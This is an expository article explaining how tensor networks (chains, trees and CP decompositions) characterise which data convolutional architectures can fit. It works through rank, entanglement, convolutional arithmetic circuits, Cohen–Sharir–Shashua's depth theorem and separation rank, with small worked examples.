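# Tensor networks as a model of neural-network inductive bias: which data an architecture can fit

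## Tensors, entanglement and inductive bias

A neural network's architecture, which people fix before training, specifies how many layers it has, which inputs each unit reads and how each layer combines its results. Training then adjusts the network's numerical weights until its outputs match a set of examples. Some architectures suit some data far better than others. Convolutional networks, whose units each read a small patch of the input, became the standard tool for images, and recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time, were for years the usual choice for text and audio. Why particular data suits a particular architecture is much less clear. In *What Makes Data Suitable for a Locally Connected Neural Network?*, Alexander, De La Vega and colleagues (2023) call the general question a fundamental open problem.

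Tensor networks partly explain which data a neural-network architecture can fit. A tensor network represents a very large array of numbers as many small arrays joined along shared axes. Physicists and numerical analysts know a good deal about which large arrays a given tensor network can represent. Certain convolutional and recurrent networks compute exactly what a tensor network computes, so the known limits on those tensor networks also limit the data these architectures can fit.

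### Inductive bias

Examples alone never determine what a learner should predict about a new case. Gordon and desJardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, illustrate this with toy blocks. A learner sees a small blue cube stay put on a table and a small red sphere roll off. "Blue blocks are stable" and "cubes are stable" both fit these observations, but they give different predictions for a small blue sphere. The learner favours one rule because of its inductive bias, which is the preference for some functions over others that its architecture and training give it before it sees any data.

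How well an inductive bias works depends on how well it matches the problem. Gordon and desJardins cite the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learner beats another on average over all possible problems, though one may well be better on the problems that actually occur. The textbook *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) applies the same idea to architectures, noting that whether a convolutional network outperforms another architecture depends heavily on the data and the task.

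Gordon and desJardins distinguish representational bias, which determines the functions available to a learner, from procedural bias, which determines the order in which the learner searches them. In a neural network, the architecture supplies the representational bias. Most of the procedural bias comes from gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Razin's *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) describes the effect of gradient descent as implicit regularization, a tendency to fit the examples with a simple function even when the training objective does not reward simplicity. Generalization, meaning accuracy on cases outside the training set, then depends on whether the function that training selects matches the true relationship between inputs and outputs.

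Nearly any architecture can represent nearly any function if it may grow without limit, so in practice representational bias depends on what an architecture can represent at a feasible size. Cohen, Sharir and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis and Design of Convolutional Networks via Hierarchical Tensor Decompositions*, call one architecture expressively efficient relative to another when it can compactly represent everything the other can, and also some functions that the other could match only by growing unfeasibly large. They caution that even the more efficient architecture can represent only a tiny fraction of all possible functions, and that its efficiency does not guarantee that those functions are useful.

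Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, doubts that architectures should impose hard limits on the functions they can represent. A convolutional network is a fully connected network with most of its weights removed and the rest shared, so it cannot represent many of the functions the full network can. Wilson would rather keep the larger set of functions and add a soft preference among those that fit equally well, since real data may obey a symmetry only approximately. The rank limits of tensor networks are also hard restrictions. They are informative about networks of practical width when the data require ranks near the limit, but much less so when a network has capacity to spare, because training's bias toward some functions then mostly determines which one it learns.

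### Tensors and the operations on them

A tensor is an array of numbers, and its order is the number of axes it has. A vector has order 1 and a matrix has order 2. Tensors are relevant to machine learning because every function of several inputs has a table of values. If a function has N inputs, each with M possible values, its table has N axes of length M and therefore M^N entries. Cohen and colleagues point out that the table for a function of a 100-by-100 gray-scale image has 10,000 axes. No computer could store that table, but a trained network represents such a table implicitly.

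Four operations are enough for what follows.

The *outer product* of vectors u, v and w, written u ⊗ v ⊗ w, is the tensor with entry u_i v_j w_k at position (i, j, k). As a table of values, it describes a function that is a product of factors, one for each input. A sum of such outer products is called a CP decomposition of the tensor it equals.

*Contraction* generalizes matrix multiplication to tensors of any order. Each entry of a matrix product comes from a row of the first matrix and a column of the second, which must have the same length, by multiplying their matching entries and summing. To contract two tensors, we choose one axis of equal length from each, multiply the entries whose indices match on those axes, and sum over that index. Contracting a tensor with one vector for every axis leaves a single number. If each vector has a 1 in one place and 0 elsewhere, that number is an entry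 of the tensor.

*Matricization* rearranges a tensor's entries into a matrix, with some axes indexing the rows and the rest indexing the columns. A tensor with four axes of length 2 becomes a 4-by-4 matrix when two axes index the rows, or a 2-by-8 matrix when one does. Choosing which axes index the rows partitions the axes, and since each axis corresponds to one input feature, it also partitions the features.

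Once the tensor is a matrix, it has a *rank*, the smallest number of column-times-row products that add up to it. A low-rank matrix takes little space to store. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a million-by-million matrix has 10^12 entries, but if its rank is 5 or less, it is exactly the product of two thin matrices with 10^7 entries in total.

Physicists draw tensors and their contractions as diagrams, following a notation that Roger Penrose published in 1971. Each tensor is a node, and each of its axes is a line leaving the node. A line between two nodes is a contraction, and a line with a free end is an axis of the result. A matrix product, for instance, is two nodes joined by a line, and each node also has one line with a free end.

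### Chains and trees

A tensor network is any such diagram. Two shapes matter most here. In a matrix product state, also known as a tensor train, the nodes form a chain, with one node for each axis of the large tensor. For four axes it reads

$$T_{ijkl}=\sum_{\alpha,\beta,\gamma}P_{i\alpha}\,Q_{\alpha j\beta}\,S_{\beta k\gamma}\,Z_{\gamma l}.$$

In a tree tensor network the nodes merge the axes in stages. Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel (2025), in *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks*, write out the case of order 4, which in slightly different letters is

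$$T_{ijkl}=\sum_{r,s}C_{rs}\Big(\sum_{a,b}G_{rab}\,U_{ia}V_{jb}\Big)\Big(\sum_{c,d}H_{scd}\,W_{kc}X_{ld}\Big).$$

One inner bracket combines features 1 and 2, and the other combines features 3 and 4. The small matrix C then joins the two pairs. The formula therefore resembles a layered network in which each unit combines two neighbours, and a convolutional network with suitable nonlinearities computes exactly this function.

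The Greek and Latin letters under the sums index the inner edges of the diagram. Each index takes R values, where R is the *width*, which physicists call the bond dimension. The width controls both the network's capacity and how much memory and computation it needs. A full tensor with N axes of length d has d^N entries, whereas a chain needs only about N·d·R² numbers. A binary tree needs about N·d·R numbers in total for the bottom nodes and R³ each for nearly all the nodes above them. With 128 two-valued features and a width of 10, the full table has about 3.4 × 10^38 entries, the chain about 25,600 and the tree about 129,000. The saving appears only at scale, since with four binary features and width 2 the tree uses 36 numbers to describe a table of 16.

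A network's diagram shows how its compact form limits what it can represent. *Understanding the Rank of Tensor Networks via an Intuitive Example-Driven Approach* (Zhou, Iacovides and colleagues, 2025) explains that if a cut divides the diagram into two connected pieces, the rank of the matching matricization is at most the product of the lengths of the edges cut. This is because contracting each side of the cut gives a matrix, and the full matricization is the product of these two matrices, whose shared axis has exactly that length. In a chain or a tree, cutting a single edge separates some groups of features from the rest, and for those groups the rank cannot exceed R. Alexander and colleagues call such partitions in a binary tree *canonical*. For four features, the canonical partitions separate one feature from the other three, or {1,2} from {3,4}.

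*Quantum-inspired tensor networks in machine learning models* (Valverde, García Olaizola and colleagues, 2026) traces the separate origins of these objects in physics and numerical analysis. Physicists developed chains in the 1990s, notably in Steven White's 1992 work, to describe quantum systems of many particles, whose states would otherwise require exponentially many numbers. Numerical analysts independently developed the same structures to compress large arrays. Wolfgang Hackbusch and Stefan Kühn introduced the tree in 2009 as the hierarchical Tucker decomposition, and Ivan Oseledets introduced the tensor train in 2011. Machine learning researchers adopted these structures in the mid-2010s. Alexander Novikov and colleagues used tensor trains to compress neural-network layers in 2015, and a year later Miles Stoudenmire and David Schwab trained a matrix product state directly as a classifier.

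### Four features

A small example shows what the rank limit does. Take four features that are each 0 or 1, and a function that equals 1 when feature 1 equals feature 2 *and* feature 3 equals feature 4, and 0 otherwise. Write e_0 = (1, 0) and e_1 = (0, 1) for the vectors that encode the two values. The table of the function is

$$A=\sum_{a,b\in\{0,1\}} e_a\otimes e_a\otimes e_b\otimes e_b,$$

with 16 entries, four of them equal to 1. Put features 1 and 2 on the rows and features 3 and 4 on the columns, with both in the order 00, 01, 10, 11. Now swap features 2 and 3, so that feature 1 must equal feature 3 and feature 2 must equal feature 4, and make the same split. The two matrices are

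$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&1\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\1&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix has rank 1 before the swap, because it is a column times a row, and rank 4 after it, the maximum for a 4-by-4 matrix.

A tree of width 2 represents the original table exactly. The node above features 1 and 2 computes one number, 1 if they agree and 0 if they differ. The node above features 3 and 4 does the same, and the root multiplies the results. The swap changes only the order of the inputs, but now neither node can compute agreement, because each feature's partner is in the other half of the tree. The edge between the halves has to carry the values of both features on its side, which makes four combinations, so the tree needs width 4. At width 2, its best approximation reproduces only two of the four ones.

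The same table also shows the difference between what an architecture can express and what training selects. Suppose a learner with a width-2 tree has seen fifteen of the sixteen entries of A. The tree can fit any value for the sixteenth, because changing one entry of a rank-1 matrix gives a matrix of rank at most 2. A learner that prefers the lowest rank across the middle split would fill in the missing entry correctly, wherever it is. Such a preference is plausible, because Razin proves that gradient-based training tends towards low rank in several types of network. But the same preference gives the wrong answer when a width-4 tree is trained on the swapped table with one of its four ones missing, because the lowest-rank completion puts a 0 there.

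### Entanglement

Rank is a crude measure of dependence. It counts a barely noticeable contribution as fully as a dominant one, and in measured data, where noise touches every entry, the rank is almost always the maximum. Entanglement is the graded version. It uses the singular values of the matricization, the non-negative numbers σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … that give the strengths of the separate column-times-row products in the matrix's best decomposition. The number of non-zero singular values is the rank. Alexander and colleagues define the entanglement of a tensor A across a partition that puts the group K of features on one side as

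$$QE(A;K)=-\sum_d \rho_d\ln\rho_d,\qquad \rho_d=\frac{\sigma_d^2}{\sum_{d'}\sigma_{d'}^2}.$$

The squared singular values, scaled to add up to 1, behave like probabilities, and the formula is their entropy. It is 0 when one product accounts for the whole matrix and ln n when n products are equally strong. A matrix whose scaled squares are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 has rank 4, but its entanglement is only 0.17, and dropping the three weak products removes 3 percent of its squared size.

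For the four features, the original table has a single non-zero singular value across the middle split, so its entanglement there is 0. The swapped table has four equal ones, and −4 · ¼ ln ¼ = ln 4 = 1.39. Other splits give other values:

| Split of the features | Original table: rank, entanglement | After swapping 2 and 3: rank, entanglement |
|---|---|---|
| One feature against three | 2, 0.69 | 2, 0.69 |
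| {1,2} against {3,4} | 1, 0 | 4, 1.39 |
| {1,3} against {2,4} | 4, 1.39 | 1, 0 |
| {1,4} against {2,3} | 4, 1.39 | 4, 1.39 |

Entanglement therefore depends on how a tensor's indices are split into two groups. A tensor can be highly entangled across one split and not at all across another. A tree with few features per node limits entanglement only across the splits set by its shape, so the order of the inputs is part of the model. In *When AI meets quantum information*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2026) describe this as one of the persistent difficulties of chain-shaped models, which must arrange an image's pixels in a line.

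The name comes from quantum mechanics, where the tensor holds the state of several particles and the same formula measures how strongly one group of particles is entangled with another. The formula also applies to any other array of numbers arranged as a matrix, such as a table of function values or an average over a dataset. Chen and colleagues state explicitly that classical neural networks contain no true quantum entanglement.

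Entanglement also differs from mutual information, the usual statistical measure of dependence, which measures how much one half of the data reveals about the other. The two are equal for the swapped table. Dividing that table by 4 gives a probability distribution in which two fair coin flips each appear twice, and the mutual information between its halves is ln 4, the same as the entanglement. They agree because the coins are fair. For a single coin that lands heads nine times in ten and its exact copy, the mutual information is 0.33 and the entanglement is 0.07, because squaring the singular values gives the more common outcome still more weight.

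The rank rule also applies here, so if a partition cuts one edge of length R, at most R singular values are nonzero and the entanglement is at most ln R. This limit is severe because it grows only logarithmically with R. Alexander and colleagues put practical widths at no more than a few thousand, and a width of 4,000 allows an entanglement of at most about 8.3. A table over 128 binary features can have an entanglement of up to 64 ln 2, about 44, between two halves of the features. A tree would need a width of 2^64 to represent a table with that much entanglement exactly.

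## How a convolutional network becomes a tree of tensors

The limits on rank and entanglement apply to a neural network only if it computes the same function as a tensor network. *On the Expressive Power of Deep Learning* (Cohen, Sharir and Shashua, 2016) describes a convolutional network that does this exactly, called the *convolutional arithmetic circuit*.

An ordinary convolutional network alternates convolution and pooling. Convolution computes weighted sums over small patches, and each sum passes through a nonlinear activation function, most often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. Pooling then replaces each small window of values with their maximum or average. The circuit has no activation function after its first layer, and it pools by multiplying the values in a window. Everything after the first layer therefore consists of sums and products, and multiplying out the brackets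 gives an explicit formula for the output.

Long products are numerically unstable, so programmers replace them with sums of logarithms. The circuit in this form is an architecture called SimNets. Cohen, Sharir and Shashua say it achieved what was then state-of-the-art accuracy in settings with limited computation. ReLU networks are far more common, but the circuit matters here mainly because theorists can analyse it exactly.

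### One input, step by step

The input is a list of N patches, x₁ to x_N, each a short vector. *Inductive Bias of Deep Convolutional Networks through Pooling Geometry* (Cohen and Shashua, 2016) gives the example of a 32-by-32 colour image with a 5-by-5 patch around every pixel, which makes 1,024 patches of 75 numbers each.

The first layer, the representation layer, applies the same M functions f₁, …, f_M to every patch. Each function is usually a weighted sum of the patch's numbers followed by an activation, so this layer is an ordinary convolution with M channels. It turns the image's N patches into N·M numbers, and the later layers use only those.

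Every hidden layer after that has a 1-by-1 convolution followed by product pooling. A 1-by-1 convolution mixes the channels at a single position and ignores the neighbouring positions. Only pooling combines different positions. With four patches and pooling windows of size 2, the whole computation is

$$\begin{aligned}
s_{i\alpha}&=\sum_{d=1}^{M}U^{(i)}_{\alpha d}\,f_d(x_i) &&\text{first convolution}\\
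p_{1\alpha}&=s_{1\alpha}s_{2\alpha},\qquad p_{2\alpha}=s_{3\alpha}s_{4\alpha} &&\text{first pooling}\\
t_{j\gamma}&=\sum_{\alpha=1}^{r_0}B^{(j)}_{\gamma\alpha}\,p_{j\alpha} &&\text{second convolution}\\
q_{\gamma}&=t_{1\gamma}t_{2\gamma} &&\text{second pooling}\\
h&=\sum_{\gamma=1}^{r_1}c_\gamma\,q_\gamma &&\text{output}
\end{aligned}$$

Here i numbers the patches, j numbers the two pooled pairs, and α and γ number the channels, with r₀ in the first hidden layer and r₁ in the second. U, B and c hold the weights. The superscripts on U and B allow the weights to differ between positions. A true convolution uses the same weights at every position, which is called weight sharing. A layer without weight sharing is *locally connected*. A classifier has one output h for each category, each with its own c, and predicts the category with the largest h.

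A small network can represent the function from the previous section, which equals 1 when feature 1 equals feature 2 and feature 3 equals feature 4. Each patch is a single binary feature x, f₁(x) is 1 when x is 0 and 0 when x is 1, and f₂(x) = x. Two channels are enough in the first hidden layer, with every U the identity matrix, and one channel is enough in the second, with B = (1 1) and c = 1.

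For the input 0, 0, 1, 1, the four positions hold (1,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (0,1) after the first convolution. Pooling multiplies each pair entry by entry, which gives (1,0) for the first pair and (0,1) for the second. The second convolution adds the two channels to get 1 for each pair, and the product of these is the output, 1. If the second feature changes to 1, the first pair becomes (1,0) times (0,1), which is (0,0), and the output is 0.

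### The coefficient tensor

To find the formula for the output, substitute each line of the computation into the next. The first pooling multiplies two sums, which gives a sum over all pairs of terms:

$$p_{1\alpha}=\sum_{d_1,d_2}U^{(1)}_{\alpha d_1}U^{(2)}_{\alpha d_2}\,f_{d_1}(x_1)f_{d_2}(x_2).$$

The second convolution takes weighted sums of these expressions over α. Write u_α^{(i)} for row α of U^{(i)}. Then

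$$t_{1\gamma}=\sum_{d_1,d_2}\Phi^{(1,\gamma)}_{d_1d_2}f_{d_1}(x_1)f_{d_2}(x_2),\qquad \Phi^{(1,\gamma)}=\sum_{\alpha}B^{(1)}_{\gamma\alpha}\;u^{(1)}_\alpha\otimes u^{(2)}_\alpha .$$

Each Φ is an M-by-M matrix made only from weights. Patches 3 and 4 give matrices Φ^{(2,γ)} in the same way. The second pooling multiplies the two expressions, the output layer adds up the channels, and the result is

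$$h=\sum_{d_1,\dots,d_4}A_{d_1d_2d_3d_4}\prod_{i=1}^{4}f_{d_i}(x_i),\qquad A=\sum_\gamma c_\gamma\,\Phi^{(1,\gamma)}\otimes\Phi^{(2,\gamma)}.$$

A is the *coefficient tensor*. It has one axis per patch, each of length M. The hidden and output weights affect the function only through A, and the input affects it only through the numbers f_d(x_i). Cohen and Shashua prove the general case by induction over the layers, since at every stage a unit computes an expression of this form over the patches below it. For N patches,

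$$h=\sum_{d_1=1}^{M}\cdots\sum_{d_N=1}^{M}A_{d_1\cdots d_N}\;f_{d_1}(x_1)\,f_{d_2}(x_2)\cdots f_{d_N}(x_N).$$

The formula for A is the order-4 tree from the previous section with one restriction. Pooling multiplies channel α at one position only by channel α at the next, so the array G_{rab} in the tree is zero unless a = b, and C_{rs} is zero unless r = s. Levine, Yakira and colleagues (*Deep Learning and Quantum Entanglement*, 2017) draw this restriction as extra nodes in the diagram, called delta tensors, whose entries are 1 when all their indices agree and 0 otherwise.

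The restriction can require extra width. The swapped table from the previous section, where feature 1 must equal feature 3 and feature 2 must equal feature 4, has rank 4 across the middle. A general tree needs width 4 only on its two upper edges and width 2 below them, but the circuit needs four channels in both hidden layers because each combination of the first two features must have its own channel before pooling.

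The entries of A are easiest to interpret when every patch closely matches one of M templates. Suppose f_d is non-zero only on template d. For an image made of templates d₁, …, d_N, only one term in the sum is non-zero, and the score is the entry A_{d₁…d_N} times the product of the corresponding f values. A is then a lookup table with an entry for every arrangement of templates. *Quantum Entanglement in Deep Learning Architectures* (2018) reads off single entries the same way, by feeding the circuit one-hot vectors.

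Cohen, Sharir and Shashua argue that about 100 templates are enough for natural images. They rely on a 2012 finding by Zoran and Weiss that a mixture of 64 Gaussians models image patches of up to 16 by 16 pixels well. They concede that quantizing patches into templates is a restrictive assumption that real images satisfy only approximately. Even for 64 patches, a table with M = 100 templates has 10^128 entries, so any usable network has to represent it in compressed form.

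### One hidden layer or many

The simplest compressed form comes from a network with a single hidden layer whose pooling window covers all N positions. With Z channels in that layer, the output is

$$h=\sum_{z=1}^{Z}c_z\prod_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\sum_{d=1}^{M}U^{(i)}_{zd}f_d(x_i)\Big),\qquad\text{so}\qquad A=\sum_{z=1}^{Z}c_z\;u^{(1)}_z\otimes\cdots\otimes u^{(N)}_z .$$

This is a CP decomposition with one term per channel. The *CP rank* of a tensor is the smallest number of terms that reproduces it exactly, so the CP rank of A is the number of channels the shallow network needs. With M^N channels, one per entry, the shallow network can represent any coefficient tensor.

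A deep network with windows of size 2 halves the number of positions at each layer and therefore has log₂ N hidden layers. The substitution that produced Φ for four patches repeats at every level:

$$\Phi^{(l,j,\gamma)}=\sum_{\alpha}B^{(l,j)}_{\gamma\alpha}\;\Phi^{(l-1,\,2j-1,\,\alpha)}\otimes\Phi^{(l-1,\,2j,\,\alpha)} .$$

At level l, each Φ is a tensor over 2^l neighbouring patches, and a single tensor at the top covers all of them. This is a tree decomposition. For photographs, the windows usually cover 2 by 2 positions, so each node joins four branches and an image with 1,024 patches needs five hidden layers.

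The deep network can compute the same CP decomposition as the shallow one if every layer after the first passes each channel on unchanged. This copy has about N·Z² more weights than the shallow network, which has roughly N·M·Z.

In their 2017 survey, Cohen and colleagues describe a one-to-one match between circuit structures and types of decomposition, in which the circuit's weights are the decomposition's parameters. Razin points out that, as a result, filling in the missing entries of a table using a tree decomposition is the same task as training the corresponding circuit on a regression problem.

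| Choice in the circuit | What it is in the tensor picture |
|---|---|
| Number of patches, N | Order of the coefficient tensor |
| Number of representation functions, M | Length of each axis |
| Number of hidden layers | Number of levels in the tree; one layer gives a CP decomposition |
| Channels in a hidden layer | Width of the edges at that level |
| Size of the pooling windows | Number of branches that each node joins |
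| Positions that share a window | Axes that the tree joins first |
| Pooling within a channel | Joining nodes that are zero unless their indices agree |
| Windows that do not overlap | A diagram without loops |
| Weight sharing | The same small matrices at every position of a level |

### The depth theorem

The depth theorem of Cohen, Sharir and Shashua concerns a deep network with windows of size 2. Let r be the smaller of r₀, the number of channels in the first hidden layer, and M. Then for almost every setting of the deep network's weights, the coefficient tensor has CP rank at least

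$$r^{N/2}.$$

A shallow network with the same representation functions therefore needs at least r^{N/2} channels to compute the same function. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of weights, so weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution have probability 0 of being an exception.

The exponent makes the bound enormous even for small networks. With 64 patches, 100 representation functions, 100 channels in each of the six hidden layers and ten output categories, the deep network has about 1.26 million weights without weight sharing and 61,000 with it. The shallow network needs at least 100³² = 10⁶⁴ channels.

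This theorem covers nearly every function the deep network can compute. Earlier theorems about depth mostly showed that some function exists that a small deep network can compute and a small shallow one cannot. Similarly, Hackbusch and Kühn motivated their tree format with one tensor that takes much less storage in that format than in CP. The theorem's broad coverage depends on product pooling. *Convolutional Rectifier Networks as Generalized Tensor Decompositions* (2016) shows that with ReLU activations and max pooling, a shallow network needs only a few channels to compute a non-negligible share of the deep network's functions.

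The proof compares matrix ranks. The coefficient tensor is arranged as a matrix with the odd-numbered patches on the rows and the even-numbered patches on the columns, which separates every pair that the first pooling layer joins.

For the shallow network, each term of the CP decomposition is an outer product of vectors, which becomes one column times one row in matrix form. A sum of Z such terms therefore has rank at most Z, however the patches are split. The cut rule from the previous section doesn't allow a higher rank. Separating odd from even patches cuts N/2 edges of the shallow diagram, but these edges all meet at a single delta tensor that forces their indices to agree, and Levine and colleagues prove that the edges of one delta tensor count only once.

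For the deep network, the first level gives matrices of the form Uᵀ·D·V, where U and V hold the first-layer weights of two neighbouring positions and D is a diagonal matrix of second-layer weights. These matrices have rank r for almost all weights. The rank can be below r only where the determinant of the r-by-r corner block is zero. This determinant is a polynomial in the weights, and it is not zero everywhere because some choice of weights turns the block into the identity matrix. Such a polynomial is zero only on a set of zero volume.

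At each later level, pooling takes the outer product of two tensors. In matrix form this is a Kronecker product, which contains a copy of the second matrix scaled by each entry of the first. The rank of a Kronecker product is the product of the two ranks, so pooling squares the rank. The next convolution adds several such matrices together. They could cancel and lower the rank, but by the same determinant argument as before, this happens only on a set of zero volume. The rank grows from r to r², r⁴ and so on, and it is at least r^{N/2} at the top.

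The function that tests whether neighbouring features agree illustrates the bound. For N binary features in N/2 neighbouring pairs, the odd-even matrix is the identity of size 2^{N/2}. The deep network needs two channels in its first hidden layer and one in every other layer, while the shallow network needs exactly 2^{N/2} channels, which is 4 for four features and about 4.3 billion for 64.

Cohen, Sharir and Shashua extend the result from exact computation to approximation. This needs a further argument because a tensor of CP rank 3 can be the limit of tensors of CP rank 2, so a shallow network might come arbitrarily close to a function it cannot compute. Matrices of rank at most Z, however, never converge to a matrix of higher rank, so a shallow network with too few channels always stays at least some fixed distance from the deep network's function.

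The theorem does not estimate that distance, which is its main weakness as a practical guide. The distance is large for the 64-feature agreement function, where all the singular values are equal and a shallow network with a million channels captures at most 0.02 percent of the table's squared size. It may also be tiny if a few singular values dominate, and rank alone is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

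### Removing a few layers

Practical networks differ by a few layers more often than they differ between one layer and the maximum. Cohen, Sharir and Shashua therefore also compare networks of intermediate depth, which stop early and pool all the remaining positions at once. If the full network has L = log₂ N hidden layers, a network with only L₂ of them needs at least r^{2^{L−L₂}} channels in its last hidden layer, where r is now the smallest channel count in the full network's representation layer and first L₂ hidden layers. With 64 patches and r = 100, the numbers are:

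| Hidden layers kept, out of 6 | Channels needed in the last one |
|---|---|
| 5 | 10⁴ |
| 4 | 10⁸ |
| 3 | 10¹⁶ |
| 2 | 10³² |
| 1 | 10⁶⁴ |

The exponent doubles with each layer removed. The same bound applies when the larger network is shallower than the maximum, so replacing a three-layer network with a two-layer one also takes 10³² channels. Cohen, Sharir and Shashua suggest that this may be why practitioners pool over very small windows. Small windows allow more layers, which make the circuit's factorization more compact. The windows are often much smaller than the image shifts that designers want the network to ignore, although pooling is usually explained as a way to make networks insensitive to small shifts.

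### Weight sharing and universality

When a shallow network shares weights across positions, the vectors u_z^{(1)}, …, u_z^{(N)} in each term of the CP decomposition are identical, and A becomes a sum of terms u_z ⊗ u_z ⊗ ⋯ ⊗ u_z. Such a tensor is symmetric, meaning that its entries do not change when the indices are reordered, so the network gives the same score to every ordering of the patches. It must give 0, 0, 1, 1 the same score as 0, 1, 0, 1, so it cannot compute the agreement function however many channels it has. A shallow network with weight sharing is therefore not *universal*, meaning that there are functions it cannot compute at any size.

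A shallow network that fails at every width is not a fair baseline for judging depth, because its failure doesn't show how complex the deep network's functions are. Cohen and Shashua therefore insist on a shallow baseline without weight sharing. The depth theorem uses this baseline and holds even when the deep network shares its weights.

A deep network with weight sharing also loses universality, but less than a shared shallow network does. It can compute the agreement function, as the example with identity matrices showed. It cannot compute the swapped function, because that function changes when two patches in the same window trade places, and the output of a circuit with shared weights does not. Higher up the tree, exchanging the two halves of the input also leaves the score unchanged. With four patches, the 24 possible orderings fall into groups of 8 that always get the same score, whereas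 a shared shallow network gives all 24 the same score.

### What the extra functions are good for

Cohen and Shashua note that depth efficiency "does not explain why these functions are useful". The deep network in the numerical example has 1.26 million adjustable weights, while the space of coefficient tensors has 10^128 dimensions. The functions the deep network can express are a negligible part of that space, just as the shallow network's functions are a negligible part of the deep network's.

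How much depth helps depends on the problem. Depth helps with the agreement function because the tree joins matching features first. If feature 1 must instead equal feature 33, feature 2 must equal feature 34, and so on through all 64 features, the shallow network still needs 2³² channels, since it treats all orderings of the inputs alike. The deep network now also needs 2³² channels in its last hidden layer, because the two features in each pair lie on opposite sides of the tree's top node.

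## Which input regions a convolutional network can relate

Whether a small deep circuit can compute a function depends on which patches the function relates to each other. Cohen and Shashua use a number called the *separation rank* to measure how strongly a function relates one group of patches to another.

### Separation rank

Divide the N patches into two groups, I and J. The separation rank of a function h across this partition is the smallest R for which

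$$h(x_1,\dots,x_N)=\sum_{\nu=1}^{R}g_\nu(x_I)\,g'_\nu(x_J).$$

Here x_I stands for the patches in I and x_J for the patches in J, and the g's can be almost any functions. Gregory Beylkin and Martin Mohlenkamp introduced the idea in 2002 for numerical work with functions of many variables.

If the separation rank is 1, h is a single product g(x_I)·g′(x_J). Changing the patches in J then only rescales the output by a factor that does not depend on the patches in I, so the output cannot indicate whether the two groups match. If h is a probability density, a separation rank of 1 means the groups are statistically independent. The four-feature agreement function has separation rank 1 for the split into {1,2} and {3,4}, because it is a product of two tests, one on each pair. After the swap it has separation rank 4, with one product for each combination of values that features 1 and 2 can take.

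Cohen and Shashua prove that a circuit's separation rank across a partition equals the rank of its coefficient tensor's matricization across the same partition. The representation functions f₁, …, f_M must be linearly independent, but this loses no generality, since we can drop any function that is a weighted sum of the others and adjust the coefficient tensor.

The separation rank is no larger than the matrix rank R. The matricized tensor can be written as a sum of R column-times-row products. Each column has one entry for every combination of channel indices for the patches in I, so it is a coefficient tensor over those patches and defines a function g_ν. Each row likewise defines a function g′_ν over J. Substituting the sum into the circuit's formula gives h as a sum of the R products g_ν g′_ν.

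The converse is harder, because the definition allows any functions g, including ones that no circuit could compute, and these might need fewer terms. Cohen and Shashua rule this out by splitting every g into a combination of products of the f's and a part orthogonal to all such combinations. Since h consists only of products of the f's, the terms with an orthogonal part must cancel when we multiply out the sum. This leaves R terms built only from the f's. Because the f's are linearly independent, h has only one coefficient tensor, so the matricized tensor is a sum of R column-times-row products and its rank is at most R.

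The equality turns a question about functions into one about matrices, but rank ignores the size of each term. Cohen and Shashua therefore also compute how far h is from the nearest separable function, as a fraction of the size of h. If the representation functions are orthonormal, this distance is

$$D=\sqrt{1-\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+\cdots}},$$

where the σ's are the singular values of the matricized coefficient tensor. A separation rank of R implies that D is at most √(1 − 1/R), so a low rank guarantees that h is close to separable. A high rank guarantees nothing. For the earlier rank-4 example with one dominant singular value, the bound is 0.87 but the actual distance is only 0.17.

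### Rank limits for windows of four

Cohen and Shashua analyse a deep circuit whose pooling windows each cover four positions. They number the patches so that the first window holds patches 1 to 4, the next holds 5 to 8, and so on up the tree. For a given partition, let S be the number of these first-layer windows that contain patches from both groups. The highest rank the circuit can reach across the partition is then at least

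$$\min(r_0,M)^{S},$$

where r₀ is the number of channels in the first hidden layer and M the number of representation functions. The determinant argument behind the depth theorem shows that almost every setting of the weights reaches the highest rank.

The lower bound comes from one convenient choice of weights, with which each window computes

$$\sum_{\gamma}f_\gamma(x_1)f_\gamma(x_2)f_\gamma(x_3)f_\gamma(x_4)$$

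and the later layers simply multiply the windows' results together. If f_γ detects template γ, a window outputs 1 when its four patches all match the same template. A partition that splits the window has to carry the template's identity across, so the window contributes a rank of min(r₀, M). An unsplit window contributes a rank of 1. Pooling multiplies ranks, which gives the power S.

The upper bound works up the tree. Each block of patches gets a number c, which limits the rank of the functions computed on that block. A single patch has c = 1. For a larger block,

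$$c=\min\Big\{M^{m},\;r\,c_1c_2c_3c_4\Big\},$$

where c₁ to c₄ belong to the four smaller blocks inside it, r is the number of channels in the layer that pools them, and m is the number of the block's patches in I or in J, whichever is smaller. If a block lies entirely on one side of the partition, m is 0 and c is 1. The limit for the whole input comes from the same formula, with the last hidden layer's channel count as r.

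A circuit over 64 patches needs three hidden layers. If min(r₀, M) is 10, the circuit reaches a rank of at least 10^16 for the partition into odd-numbered and even-numbered patches, because that partition splits all 16 windows. For the partition into patches 1 to 32 and patches 33 to 64, the rank is at most the number of channels in the last hidden layer, because each of the four 16-patch blocks that meet at the top lies on one side and so has c = 1. That layer would need 10^16 channels for the rank to reach 10^16.

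A network with one hidden layer, by contrast, treats all such partitions alike. The depth theorem leaves open why the functions that depth adds are useful. Cohen and Shashua suggest that they are useful because they relate certain groups of patches very strongly, and a deep network of modest size can represent them.

Cohen and Shashua's distance measure, D, supports part of this answer. With the convenient weights, all the non-zero singular values are equal, so D is √(1 − 10^−16) for the odd-even partition, and the function is almost as far from separable as any function can be. Cohen and Shashua note that they have no such result for typical weights. Almost every deep circuit has the maximal rank, but its function may still be close to a separable one.

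### How pooling geometry selects the partitions

In the theorem, patches are identified by their position in the tree, and the shape of the pooling windows determines where those patches sit in the image. With ordinary 2-by-2 windows, the odd-even partition is a checkerboard, and the partition into first and second halves separates the top of the image from the bottom. An ordinary convolutional network can therefore relate neighbouring pixels even when it is narrow, but it must be very wide to relate large distant regions in detail.

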